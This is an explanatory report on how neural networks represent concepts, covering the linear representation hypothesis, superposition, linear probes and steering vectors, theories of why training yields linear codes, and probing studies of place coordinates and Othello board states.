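# How neural networks represent concepts: linearity, recurrence and depth

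## What the three questions ask

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing many intermediate lists of numbers. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the rules for these numbers by adjusting the network's internal settings, called weights, until the outputs are good. Researchers therefore have to study the trained network to learn how it represents a concept, such as a place, a sentiment or whether a statement is true. This report examines three claims about these representations. The first is that concepts are directions in the network's numbers and combine by addition. The second is that the network computes them in a single pass, without the feedback loops of the human brain. The third is that abstract content may arise in earlier layers than those where researchers usually find it.

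When a language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, processes the words "The train from Lyon arrived in Paris", it first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. At this stage the vector for "Paris" is the same whether the word means the French capital, the town in Texas or a person. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each layer has an attention step, which moves information from one token's vector to another's, and a multilayer perceptron, which works on each token's vector separately. Through attention, the vector for "Paris" can pick up the information that "train" and "Lyon" came before it. After some layers, that vector may encode that Paris is the city in France, that it is a capital, and roughly where it is. The vector at a given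 layer is the network's activation there.

The layers do not overwrite the vector. Each adds its own output to what is already there, and Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, named the running total the residual stream. After layer *l* it is

> h_l = h_0 + o_1 + o_2 + … + o_l

where h_0 is the vector from the lookup and o_k is what layer k added. In small models this vector has hundreds of entries, in large ones it can have tens of thousands. After the last layer, a final step converts it into a score for every possible next token.

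This network is feedforward, meaning that each layer affects only later layers. Layer 10 affects layer 11 and everything after it, but never layer 9. Bau (2024) points out in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that each layer in a feedforward network therefore fully determines all the layers after it. In a transformer, "layer" here has to mean the vectors at all the tokens together, since attention mixes them. In a recurrent network, the output of a unit or layer feeds back to influence itself or earlier stages. The brain has many such loops. A chatbot also has a kind of loop, because every word it writes becomes input for the next, but that loop runs outside a single pass through the network.

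### Three claims that can fail separately

Each of the claims can hold without the others, though the same models supply evidence for all of them. Recurrent networks can use linear codes. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the idea's prominence to recurrent language models of 2013, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". Another recurrent design in the survey, the gated recurrent unit, instead tracks a token's position with a code of concentric shells. Feedforward networks also use more than one kind of code. GPT-2 small, a transformer, represents the sentiment of film reviews along a direction but the days of the week around a circle. Such circles affect what a model does. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues) reports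 that moving a language model's activation along one changed its answer as predicted.

Another question is how deep in the network a direction appears, since it can appear at any layer. In the studies that Lee and colleagues collect, the shift from masculine to feminine nouns is a direction in the last layer of Meta's LLaMA 2 7B, while the latitude and longitude of places are about as readable halfway through a network as they ever become.

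The claim about recurrence also differs in kind from the other two. A transformer's pass is feedforward by design, so no experiment is needed to establish that. Experiments can help determine whether one pass is enough to form the concepts that a brain forms with feedback, and how far extra layers or generated text can substitute for the missing loops. Finding that a model represents latitude linearly is not evidence either way.

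### What "linear" can mean

The claim about directions is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised it, stating that networks represent features of the input as directions in activation space. In this literature, a "feature" is a concept, meaning some property of the input. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that this statement covers a family of different claims. Three of these claims matter most.

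One is a constant offset between paired inputs. If the relation between a country and its capital is linear in this sense, then

> h(Paris) − h(France) ≈ h(Tokyo) − h(Japan) ≈ v

for a single vector v that serves every pair. Adding v to the activation for "Italy" should then land near "Rome". A vector that researchers add to an activation in order to change the output goes by the name of steering vector.

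A different claim is that a weighted sum of the entries of the activation h can read out a concept. This means there are weights w and a constant b such that w·h + b, the sum of each entry times its weight, plus b, gives the latitude of the place, or is positive exactly when the text is about a capital. Researchers fit these weights on labelled examples and call the result a linear probe.

The most ambitious version is that the whole activation is a sum of concept vectors:

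> h = b + x_1·W_1 + x_2·W_2 + x_3·W_3 + …

with W_1 the direction for "city", say, W_2 the direction for "France", and each x the strength of that concept in the input at hand. An offset concerns pairs of inputs and a probe concerns one concept at a time. The sum is a claim about everything in the vector.

Yao and colleagues show why a probe and a steering vector are not interchangeable, even though both are lists of the same length. Suppose that in two dimensions the offset for a concept is (1, 1) and the probe weights are also (1, 1). If we stretch the first coordinate tenfold and shrink the weights that follow to compensate, the network computes exactly what it did before. But the offset becomes (10, 1), and the probe that still gives the old answers becomes (0.1, 1), so the two are now almost 80 degrees apart. Comparing probes with steering vectors by angle therefore requires choosing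 how to measure angles. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, proposed a way under which offset, readout and steering fit together, though their argument covers only a model's final layer.

An activation can also be a sum of concept vectors without a readout being able to recover which concepts are present. For this reason, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng treat storing features linearly and decoding them linearly as separate claims in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*. For example, suppose three concept vectors of equal length lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and every activation is exactly the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. The activation is then zero both when all three concepts are present and when none is, so no readout could distinguish the two cases. Networks in superposition,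 which hold more concepts than they have dimensions, can still work with vectors crowded in this way as long as few concepts are present at once.

A sum also does not preserve the order of its terms. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, call the additive picture a "bag of features" and ask whether networks have structure beyond it, as most computer programs do. If an activation held only the vectors for "Paris", "Lyon" and "north of", it would not specify which city is north of the other. Bau describes an earlier version of this problem from the connectionist literature of 1987, in which two groups of neurons coded the horizontal and vertical positions of a point. When they had to encode two points at once, the code did not show which horizontal value went with which vertical one.

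A linear representation can also have more than one dimension. Chris Olah, one of the contributors to *Toy Models of Superposition*, conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the 2022 definition had combined two ideas, that each feature is one-dimensional and that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense. He cares mostly about the second, which he splits into composition as addition (several concepts present at once add up) and intensity as scaling (a stronger concept is a longer vector). A concept that fills a plane, such as a circle of weekdays, can satisfy both properties. So whether the circle in GPT-2 is a counterexample depends on which definition is used, and a fair amount of disagreement in this literature comes from such differences in definition.

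Whatever the definition, a network that uses a linear code need not be linear itself. Elhage and colleagues describe networks as linear functions interspersed with nonlinear ones, and they write that features are "almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input"; only the map from features to activations is linear. The phrases "good", "not good", "bad" and "not bad" show why the nonlinear steps are needed. Suppose the sentiment of each phrase is scored with one weight per word plus a constant. The weight on "not" must be negative if "good" is to score positive and "not good" negative, but it must be positive if "bad" is to score negative and "not bad" positive. No weighted sum of the words can do both, so a network that gets all four right has to compute sentiment with its nonlinear steps. It can then write the result along a single direction, where a weighted sum of the activation can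 recover it.

### Strong, weak and testable versions

One question is how many concepts the hypothesis covers. Smith (2024), in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*, distinguished a weak form, that "some or many" of the features a network uses are directions, from a strong form, that "all (or the vast majority of)" them are. Smith, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind but wrote in a personal capacity, considered the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative, because examples of linear codes, however many, don't show what the rest of the network is doing. Lee and colleagues restate the two forms as "some" and "all", which affects how much a counterexample matters. A single curved code refutes the claim about "all" features, at least for anyone who counts curved codes as nonlinear. It is only one data point against the claim about "the vast majority",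 and nobody has a census of features to compare it with.

The weak form has the opposite problem. Lee and colleagues complain that no result can refute it, because a defender can always reply that the concept tested was not one of the "some". They also point out that evidence from one model may not carry over to the next, which is trained on different data and has a different architecture. By their count from Google Scholar, 11 new papers mentioned the hypothesis by name in 2023, 149 in 2024 and 447 in 2025. Many of the papers they classify assume the hypothesis to justify a method and do not test it.

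The survey proposes replacing the general question of whether the hypothesis is true with testable claims, which must specify the model, the location inside it, the concept, and the data on which the concept varies. It includes a case for each of these four.

- Word vectors known as GloVe scored 75% on one set of analogy questions and below 30% on a larger set, so the data matter.
- Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello. The probes did poorly (62–75%) when asked for black and white discs and reached 99% when asked for "mine" and "yours". Same network, same boards, a different definition of the concept.
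- Merullo and colleagues found a linear relation between countries and capitals in two language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B, but none between companies and their chief executives. Pairs that often occur together in the training text tended to have one.
- The mathematical arguments of Park and colleagues hold for the final layer, while most experiments find the clearest linear codes in the middle.

With the four things fixed, Lee and colleagues define a linear representation by an inequality. Model M represents a concept linearly at location *l*, over data D, if there exist a W and a b such that

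> E[ ℓ( W·h(x) + b, y(x) ) ] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D

Here x is an input, such as the sentence about the train, and h(x) is the activation of M at *l* for that input. y(x) is the correct value of the concept, for example the latitude of Paris, or 1 for "capital" and 0 for "not a capital". W is a table of weights and b is a constant, so W·h(x) + b is the linear readout. The loss ℓ measures how far the readout is from the correct value, E takes the average over the data, and ε is the error we tolerate. If ℓ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the left side is one minus the accuracy, so ε = 0.05 requires 95% accuracy.

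This is an improvement because a reader can now check the claim and find it false. However, the researcher still chooses ε, and how demanding the claim is depends on D. An activation in LLaMA 2 7B has 4,096 entries. With fewer example sentences than that, some W and b will almost always separate them perfectly, even if the labels are random. The inequality is therefore informative only when D is much broader than the examples used for fitting, which in practice means scoring the readout on new inputs.

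Lee and colleagues separate the formation of a representation from its use, and the inequality covers only formation. Formation concerns whether the path from the input to the activation makes the concept available to a linear readout, while use concerns whether the rest of the network depends on that concept to produce the output. Suppose the text so far is "Paris, the capital of", and a probe reads "France" off the activation with perfect accuracy. The probe alone cannot show use, because the information might have no effect on the next word. To test use, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by replacing the part of the activation that codes for France with the part that codes for Italy and checking whether the model now continues with "Italy". By the survey's definition, a network uses a linear representation if such a replacement produces the corresponding change in behaviour.

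### What counts as abstract, and what counts as early

Abstract content is information that stays the same when the wording, language, image or context changes. To test for it, one fits a readout (W and b in the inequality) on data from some contexts, then measures its loss on data from others without refitting.

The train example shows why the freezing matters. Before the first layer, "Paris" has the same vector in every sentence. A probe for "this text concerns the French capital", trained on sentences that either contain that word or name some other city, will score perfectly at this point because it only needs to detect the word. The same probe will fail on "la capitale française" or "the city where the Louvre stands", and it will give a false positive on Paris, Texas. A high score in an early layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer represents the concept, unless the same probe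 still works when the wording changes. This matters more for the claim about depth than for the other two.

"Early" also has to be defined relative to a model's depth, because models differ so much in their number of layers. Agarwal and colleagues, whose work Lee and colleagues summarise, looked for sycophancy, refusal, truthfulness and several other traits in a 28-layer model and found that probes and steering vectors worked best at layer 15, which is 54% of the way through. In GPT-3, which has 96 layers, layer 15 is 16% of the way through. Comparisons across models therefore use the fraction of depth, with early, intermediate and late meaning roughly the first, middle and last third. Even at the same fraction, the amount of computation behind a concept can differ several times over between models. A third of the way through GPT-3 is layer 32, and by then the input has passed through more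 layers than the smaller model has in total.

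## Theory: why concepts might be stored as directions

A transformer layer largely takes weighted sums of the vectors it receives. Elhage and colleagues took this as a reason to expect concepts to be directions. If "capital city" lies along a direction, a single neuron in the next layer can detect it with suitable weights, whereas the network would need more than one step to recover a concept from a nonlinear code. Writing a concept along a direction is also easy. A neuron that matches its input against a template fires more strongly when the match is closer, so its output already grows with the strength of the concept.

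A space of 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model presumably has to represent many more concepts than that. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network uses directions that are not quite at right angles, so the concepts interfere with one another to some extent.

### More concepts than dimensions

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in networks small enough to analyse completely. Each network received a list of n numbers, squeezed it into m dimensions (with m smaller than n) and tried to restore the list. Each number stood for the strength of a concept. It was zero with probability S and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, because most concepts are absent from most inputs. Few words refer to Martin Luther King, for instance. The squeezed version h was the sum of the vectors W_i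 for the concepts present, each multiplied by its strength x_i, and the network restored each number as

> x'_i = ReLU( W_i·h + b_i )

where b_i is a constant and ReLU, a rectifier, turns negative numbers into zero. The network learned the directions and constants by minimising the squared differences between x and x', with more weight on the more important concepts.

Without the rectifier, the network gave the m most important concepts perpendicular directions and ignored the rest, however sparse the data. With it, the network stored more concepts as the data became sparser. A network with two dimensions and five concepts stored only two concepts when the data were dense. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, in a pentagon.

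An example with three equally important concepts in two dimensions shows why this works. The best arrangement is the earlier one, with the vectors 120 degrees apart and pointing to the corners of an equilateral triangle. If the vectors have length 1, the dot product of any two is −0.5. Suppose the constants are zero and every concept that is present has strength 1.

| Concepts present | Readouts W_i·h | After the rectifier |
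|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one concept is present, all the errors are negative and the rectifier removes them. When two are present, both are recovered, but at half strength. The size of this problem depends on how often concepts occur together. If each of the three concepts appears independently in 5% of inputs, then 95% of the inputs with at least one concept have exactly one. If each appears in half of the inputs, that share falls to 43%.

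For the version without a rectifier, Elhage and colleagues adapted an earlier result on linear networks, in which the loss is roughly

> Σ_i I_i·(1 − |W_i|²)² + Σ_i≠j I_j·(W_i·W_j)²

with I_i the importance of concept i. The sum on the left falls as the network represents more concepts, and the sum on the right grows with their overlap, which they call interference. Because the overlap enters squared, a negative one costs as much as a positive one, and squeezing in an extra concept never pays. The rectifier makes negative overlaps free whenever only one concept is present. Positive overlaps remain a problem, and *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026), which still uses the 2022 setup, applies the term "harmful interference" to them. A pentagon cannot avoid positive overlaps, since its neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart. The toy networks coped by learning slightly negative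 constants, which cut off small values.

The concepts in these tests were independent of one another, unlike real concepts. In further runs, some concepts always appeared together. The networks gave these concepts perpendicular directions when there was room and neighbouring directions when there wasn't. Concepts that never appeared together got opposite directions.

### Storing concepts and reading them out

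The concepts in the triangle are linearly represented, because the activation is the sum of their vectors, but they are not linearly accessible, because no linear probe can recover their strengths. A probe for the first concept would have to respond with 1 to W_1 and with 0 to W_2 and W_3. But the three vectors add up to zero, so any linear probe's responses to them also add up to zero rather than 1. The closest possible responses are 2/3, −1/3 and −1/3, which are off by a third even when only one concept is present.

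A nonlinear decoder does better. When at most two concepts are present, it can find the two directions on either side of the activation and solve exactly for the two strengths.

Garg and colleagues show how this difference affects the number of dimensions a layer needs. Suppose a layer has to hold m concepts, of which at most k are present at once. If any decoder is allowed, 2006 results from the field of compressed sensing imply that on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions are enough. If the decoder has to be linear, Garg and colleagues prove that on the order of k²·log m dimensions are enough, and that at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) are necessary.

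A probe for one concept also responds slightly to every other concept present. If k concepts are present, each of these responses has to stay below about ε/k to keep the total error below ε. Random directions in d dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√d, so d has to grow with (k/ε)². It has to grow only logarithmically with the total number of concepts.

With the constants from the proof, a million concepts fit into about 22,000 dimensions if ten are present at once and the error must stay below 0.5, which is just small enough to tell a concept at full strength from an absent one. A billion concepts need about 33,000 dimensions. With twenty present at once, a million concepts need about 88,000. These are worst-case guarantees, so a network that does well only on typical inputs may need fewer. The rectifier that made the triangle work does not help much at this scale, because the lower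 bound also holds for probes that only have to classify each concept as present or absent.

Interference can also make a concept's vector and its probe differ. If "happy" has the vector (1, 0) and "cat" has the vector (1, 1), the two vectors are 45 degrees apart. The probe (0, 1) responds to "cat" and ignores "happy", while the probe (1, −1) does the reverse, so both readouts are perfect. In an extreme case that Garg and colleagues construct, all the concepts have vectors in almost the same direction, and each vector is almost perpendicular to its own probe. This requires long vectors, because if all vectors and probes have length close to 1 and the errors are small, a concept's vector and its probe must nearly coincide.

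The distinction matters for sparse autoencoders, small networks that researchers train to rewrite activations as sums of a few learned directions. These networks have separate weights for reading and writing. On this analysis, a concept need not have a single "true" direction, though there has been some confusion about which set of weights gives it.

### What next-token training favours

That concepts fit does not mean that training puts them there. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, argue that it does, because of how a language model turns its last activation into a prediction. After a context x, the model gives each possible next token y the probability

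> P(y | x) = exp( f(x)·g(y) ) / Σ_z exp( f(x)·g(z) )

where f(x) is the activation after the last layer, g(y) is a vector that the model has learned for token y, and z runs over all tokens. This formula is the softmax. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the model gives more probability to the token that actually came next.

Jiang and colleagues suppose that a set of yes-or-no concepts determines each token. "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles that the next word is royal but leaves its gender open. Taking logarithms of the softmax gives

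> log P(king | x) − log P(queen | x) = f(x)·( g(king) − g(queen) )

Now suppose that, in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of the male word against the female one are the same for "king" and "queen" as for "man" and "woman". Then g(king) − g(queen) and g(man) − g(woman) have the same dot product with every such f(x), so they can differ only in directions orthogonal to all of these f(x). The constant offset between pairs therefore follows from probabilities alone. The assumption holds if the concepts are statistically independent, but Jiang and colleagues concede that it is a stringent condition for real language.

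Another argument starts from contexts that settle a word's gender. For example, "Her Majesty the" can be followed by "queen" but not "king". A softmax can never output a probability of exactly zero, so training keeps increasing f(x)·(g(queen) − g(king)) indefinitely, where f(x) is the context's vector and g gives each word's vector. Many directions would allow this product to grow, but by a known result on losses of this shape, gradient descent settles on the one that separates the "female" contexts from the "male" ones by the widest margin. That direction depends only on the contexts, so it is the same for every pair of words that differ in gender. *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-Token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) calls such a tendency implicit bias because it comes from the objective and the algorithm, without an explicit term in the loss to enforce it.

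Jiang and colleagues prove a narrower result than this sketch. Their theorem covers one concept in isolation, with one context for each of its two values and f held fixed. A companion theorem covers the case where f is also trained, and shows that the offsets of f line up with those of g if all the vectors start with equal length and at right angles to each other. In both cases, the alignment becomes perfect only in the limit of infinite training.

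In simulations with three to seven random concepts, the average cosine between offsets for the same concept (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) was about 0.97 or higher. For LLaMA 2 7B, the researchers took the same sentences in two languages, averaged the differences between their activations, and compared this average with the offsets for 27 concepts in the model's token vectors. The French–Spanish difference aligned better with related concepts than with unrelated ones, as the theory predicts, but the cosines were lower than in the simulations and fell short of the perfect alignment the theory derives in the limit.

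### Angles, random vectors and the last layer

The stretching that separated a probe from an offset in the earlier example also changes the angles among the g vectors, without changing the softmax probabilities. Park and colleagues measure angles with what they call the causal inner product. Under this measure, concepts that can vary independently, such as male–female and English–French, should have perpendicular vectors. Lee and colleagues report finding such right angles for a range of concepts in LLaMA 2 7B.

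Right angles are weak evidence, however, because random vectors in high-dimensional spaces are also nearly perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, or within about a degree of perpendicular. Golechha and Nandi raised this objection in 2024. Golechha and colleagues added that whitening, which rescales a space so that its vectors spread equally in all directions, can make random vectors nearly perpendicular even when the concepts are not independent.

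Park and colleagues responded with evidence from nested concepts. They found that the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal" is nearly perpendicular to the vector for "animal", but that this does not hold when a random vector r replaces "animal". Lee and colleagues consider this contrast largely trivial because, when r is unrelated to "mammal", (mammal − r)·r is close to −|r|², which is not zero whatever the model has learned. This objection does not apply to parallel offsets. Random vectors in high dimensions are almost never parallel, so a high cosine between king − queen and man − woman still needs an explanation.

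All of these theorems concern the last layer. The f(x) in the softmax is by definition the vector just before the final step, and training acts directly on its dot products with g. An activation halfway through the network affects the prediction only through further nonlinear layers, which could straighten a curved code before the softmax. Lee and colleagues therefore object when researchers cite the theorems to justify linear methods at intermediate layers, where experiments mostly find the clearest linear codes.

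### The argument from architecture

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) offer a reason that could apply at other depths. They consider transformers in which each layer applies the same weights at every token position and adds its output to the residual stream, and some components read the stream linearly. These components include the final step, which scores possible next tokens, and the circuit in each attention head that determines what the head copies from one token to another.

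Suppose one of these components reads "France" from the activation h with a fixed set of weights w. Then w·h must have the same value for "I went to Paris" and "I visited Marseille", so any difference between the two activations must be perpendicular to w. The information about France therefore lies in a subspace that does not depend on the context, in this case a single line. Saurez and colleagues call this result Invariant Subspace Necessity.

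The proof is short because the definitions already contain most of the result. The theorem covers "communicable" features, and a feature counts as communicable only if a linear readout can recover it in every context, so it is hardly surprising that such a feature has a fixed linear readout. The theorem leaves open how many of the concepts a model uses are communicable, which is an empirical question. The multilayer perceptrons, for instance, apply a nonlinearity to their weighted sums, so they could use a concept that no single linear readout recovers.

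To test whether the linear readout matters, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its linear final step with a small nonlinear network. The model solved about 95% of the validation problems, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%, compared with about 1% for guessing. With some random starting points, the model arranged the numbers in a circle anyway, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. A nonlinear readout evidently allows the model to use codes that a linear probe cannot read.

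Saurez and colleagues present this as a test against the explanation from training dynamics. I don't think the experiment can separate the two, 

because the theorems of Jiang and colleagues assume that the softmax acts directly on the activation in question, and the nonlinear readout removes that condition as well. The result fits both explanations.

Saurez and colleagues also derive a shortcut for finding directions. The vector for the token "France" should point along the direction for France. In LLaMA3-8B, they compared the vector for a class word with the average vectors of prompts that describe a class without naming it. The word's vector was closer to the average for its own class than to those for other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads, depending on the dataset. The strict claim that a token's vector is proportional to the concept's direction is too strong, because the vector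 for "France" also encodes being a country. Before using the vector as a probe, they subtract the average over all the class words to remove what the words share.

### How abstraction develops during training

In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) follow training from start to finish in a case simple enough to solve exactly. Each input has two properties, shape (square or circle) and colour (red or blue). Their measure of abstraction is the cosine α between two differences in average activation, red squares minus red circles and blue squares minus blue circles. It is 1 if the direction for shape is the same in both colours.

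This α governs whether a probe transfers to a new context. If a researcher fits a shape probe on red inputs and tests it on blue ones, the error is approximately

> error ≈ Φ( −s·α )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and s is the distance between blue squares and blue circles, divided by twice the spread of the activations along the probe. With s = 2, the error is 2% at α = 1, 16% at α = 0.5 and 50%, no better than guessing, at α = 0.

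A component that codes the combination of properties, by setting red squares and blue circles apart from the other two classes, pulls α below 1. If ν is the strength of this component relative to that of shape, then α = (1 − ν)/(1 + ν). The inputs and the training targets each have their own ν. A network with one hidden layer and no nonlinearities ends training at

> α_end = (1 − √(ν_in·ν_target)) / (1 + √(ν_in·ν_target))

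So abstraction ends up perfect if either the inputs or the targets lack the combination component, and lower otherwise. The targets of next-token prediction are noisy, which may leave α well below the perfect alignment that Jiang and colleagues derive for their simplified problem. Abstraction can also rise above its final level during training. A network that starts with very small weights gets close to α = 1 and can stay there for a long time before α declines, so a direction that looks perfect when training stops might have got worse with more training.

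Yang and colleagues then extend the solution to L hidden layers, still linear, under the assumption that all layers amplify a given component equally. The last hidden layer ends at

> artanh α_end = (1/(L+1))·artanh α_in + (L/(L+1))·artanh α_target

and on the same artanh scale, abstraction changes in equal steps from the input to the last layer. Suppose the inputs have α = 0 and the targets α = 0.6. Then the last layer ends at 0.33 with one hidden layer, at 0.48 with three and at 0.55 with nine, and in the nine-layer network the third layer ends at about 0.2. Deeper layers are more abstract here because the targets are more abstract than the inputs. In the opposite case, abstraction falls with depth. Small convolutional networks with nonlinearities, which the researchers trained on pictures of coloured shapes, also became more abstract from layer to layer, and deeper networks ended with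 more abstract last layers.

For nonlinear networks, the theory covers only those with two layers, in the limit of infinite width. Yang and colleagues prove that two nonlinearities, the error function and the leaky ReLU, multiply α by a factor between 0 and 1, so they never strengthen the alignment and generally weaken it. With a plain ReLU, clean targets no longer guarantee perfect abstraction. In the symmetric case that Yang and colleagues solve, perfect abstraction also requires the inputs to carry shape at least as strongly as they carry the combination.

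If nonlinearities blur directions, removing one should sharpen them. The researchers tested this by removing the nonlinearity from the multilayer perceptron just before the layer they measured and rerunning the model. In DINOv3, an image model from Meta, the abstraction of shape rose or stayed the same at every layer. In the final layer of Gemma 4 E2B, a language model from Google, abstraction rose for all 18 bilingual concepts tested, such as English–Spanish, each with 80 word pairs like "man" and "hombre". Probes generalised as well or better for 17 of the 18, with an average gain in accuracy of about one percentage point.

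The effect is consistent but small. Both models use the GELU nonlinearity, which the proof does not cover. The model also does not normally compute with the altered activations, so although a better probe on them is a better measuring tool, it is little evidence of how the model itself uses the concept.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the effect of depth in the brain, using public recordings from macaques. They compared V4 with IT, the next stage of the visual pathway that processes objects, and sorted pictures by whether the object was natural and whether it had limbs. Both properties were significantly more abstract in IT, and linear probes generalised better there. This matches the prediction, but it is only one comparison, and any theory in which the visual system gradually makes object properties easier to read would predict the same result. The comparison also cannot separate the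 effect of depth from that of feedback, which is present in the brain but not in the model.

### From simplified models to trained ones

Some of these theorems apply to trained models more directly than others. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues covers every possible arrangement of vectors, so it holds however a model is trained. Once someone works out its constants, the bound can in principle rule out claims that a layer makes a certain number of concepts linearly readable, with a given number present and a given error. Their upper bound only establishes that a good arrangement exists. Gradient descent may not find it, and a model may not have that many concepts to store.

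Theorems about training apply to a real model only to the extent that it meets their assumptions, and some of these are hard to check. For example, nobody has a list of the concepts behind a body of text, let alone their probabilities. Elhage and colleagues wrote of their results that "it's very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and suspected that the neat polygons were at least partly peculiar to the toy model.

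A successful prediction does little to distinguish between theories that share it. A shared direction for gender in the last layer, for example, would fit the arguments from odds, gradient descent and linear readouts. A failed prediction can be more informative. In the exact solution for deep linear networks, abstraction changes monotonically from the first layer to the last, whatever the data, so it cannot peak in the middle. If α peaked there in a language model, at least one of the theorem's assumptions would not hold for that model. A peak in probe accuracy is not enough to show a peak in α, because accuracy also depends on s, the separation of the classes relative to their spread, which can change from layer to layer even where α keeps rising.

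## Reading concepts out with linear probes

There are theoretical reasons to expect linear codes, but only measurements on trained networks can establish where they exist. The most common tool is the linear probe, a weighted sum w·h + b that predicts a concept from an activation h. Fitting a probe is easy, so most of the effort goes into ruling out other explanations for a high score.

### A probing study step by step

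Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether language models hold the coordinates of places. They collected 39,585 place names, such as "Los Angeles" and "Caspian Sea", with their latitudes and longitudes. They ran each name through a model and saved the activation at the name's last token in every layer. For one layer of LLaMA 2 7B, this gives a table with a row for each place and 4,096 columns.

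They then chose the weights that minimise

> Σ_i ( y_i − w·h_i )² + λ·|w|²

where h_i is the activation for place i and y_i is its latitude. The sum on the left measures how far the predictions are from the true values. The term with λ penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to fit accidents of the sample. For a yes-or-no concept the probe outputs a probability, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

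The next step is to test the probe on places that were not used to fit it. The split between fitting and test data has to be chosen carefully. For example, another dataset in the study contains titles such as "Queen's Bohemian Rhapsody", and the probe has to predict their release dates. If some Queen songs were in the fitting set and others in the test set, the probe could get the decade roughly right from the band alone. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore kept all works by the same artist on the same side of the split. They also rewrote "Dallas County, Iowa" as "Iowa's Dallas County" so that the last token would not be the name of the state.

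Even a good score on new examples can come from the probe instead of the network. Suppose a researcher flips a coin for each of a thousand cities, labels the city "heads" or "tails", and keeps that label in every sentence that mentions it. No language model has learned these labels, but a probe with 4,096 weights can memorise each city's label and so be right about new sentences that mention the same cities. It could memorise a real concept such as "is a capital" in the same way. The useful measure is therefore how far the score for the real labels exceeds the score for random ones. *Probing Artificial Neural Networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) cites a 2019 experiment by Hewitt and Liang in which an overly flexible probe memorised random labels. This is one reason to keep probes simple. A probe of unlimited flexibility could identify objects from the raw signals of the retina,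 even though the retina does not recognise objects.

To check whether a probe's result depends on training, researchers can compare it with the result from an untrained copy of the network, whose weights are still random. Random weights scramble the input but don't erase it, so a probe can recover anything that is easy to compute from the input, such as whether a text contains the word "Paris", even from an untrained network.

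### Othello and the choice of concept

The board game Othello illustrates why the untrained control matters. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. It had to predict a legal next move from only the list of moves so far, such as "A4". It never received the rules or a picture of the board. The trained network's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy. The rate was still only 0.02% when the training data excluded all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves, so the network had not simply memorised games.

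Predicting legal moves is hard without knowing where the discs are, so Li and colleagues fitted linear probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. These were right 77–80% of the time, compared with 71–73% for the same kind of probe on the untrained network. On average 53% of the squares are empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would score about 76%. The linear probes had evidently picked up little about colour. A nonlinear probe got its error below 2%, so the activations did contain information about colour. Li and colleagues concluded that any representation of the board "does not have a simple linear form".

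Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained network but changed the labels from black and white to whether a disc belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). This raised the accuracy of linear probes from 62–75% to 99%. On 1,000 games not used to fit them, the probes reached that level by the middle of the network and peaked at 99.6%.

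Two of the figures that Nanda and colleagues report need some caution. Their probes on an untrained network scored only 34–37%, about what guessing among three options would give and far below the 71–73% that Li and colleagues found. The 99% accuracy is well above even Li and colleagues' baseline, though they measured theirs with black and white as the labels. Nanda and colleagues also list 91% for "mine" and "yours" at the input, before any layer. This figure probably belongs one layer later, because at the input their probe could tell empty squares from occupied ones only 77% of the time.

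The labels make a difference because a disc's colour depends on both whether it is "mine" or "yours" and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. A disc is black when m·t = +1 and white when m·t = −1. If the activation holds m and t along two directions, no weighted sum of them gives their product, for the same reason that no weighted sum of words could score both "not good" and "not bad" correctly. A nonlinear probe can compute the product itself, so its success with black and white did not mean that the network had encoded those colours nonlinearly.

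In hindsight, it makes sense for the network to represent the discs as "mine" and "yours". The rules are then the same for both players, so a single set of weights can find the legal moves for either side. The people who chose the first labels had a different concept in mind.

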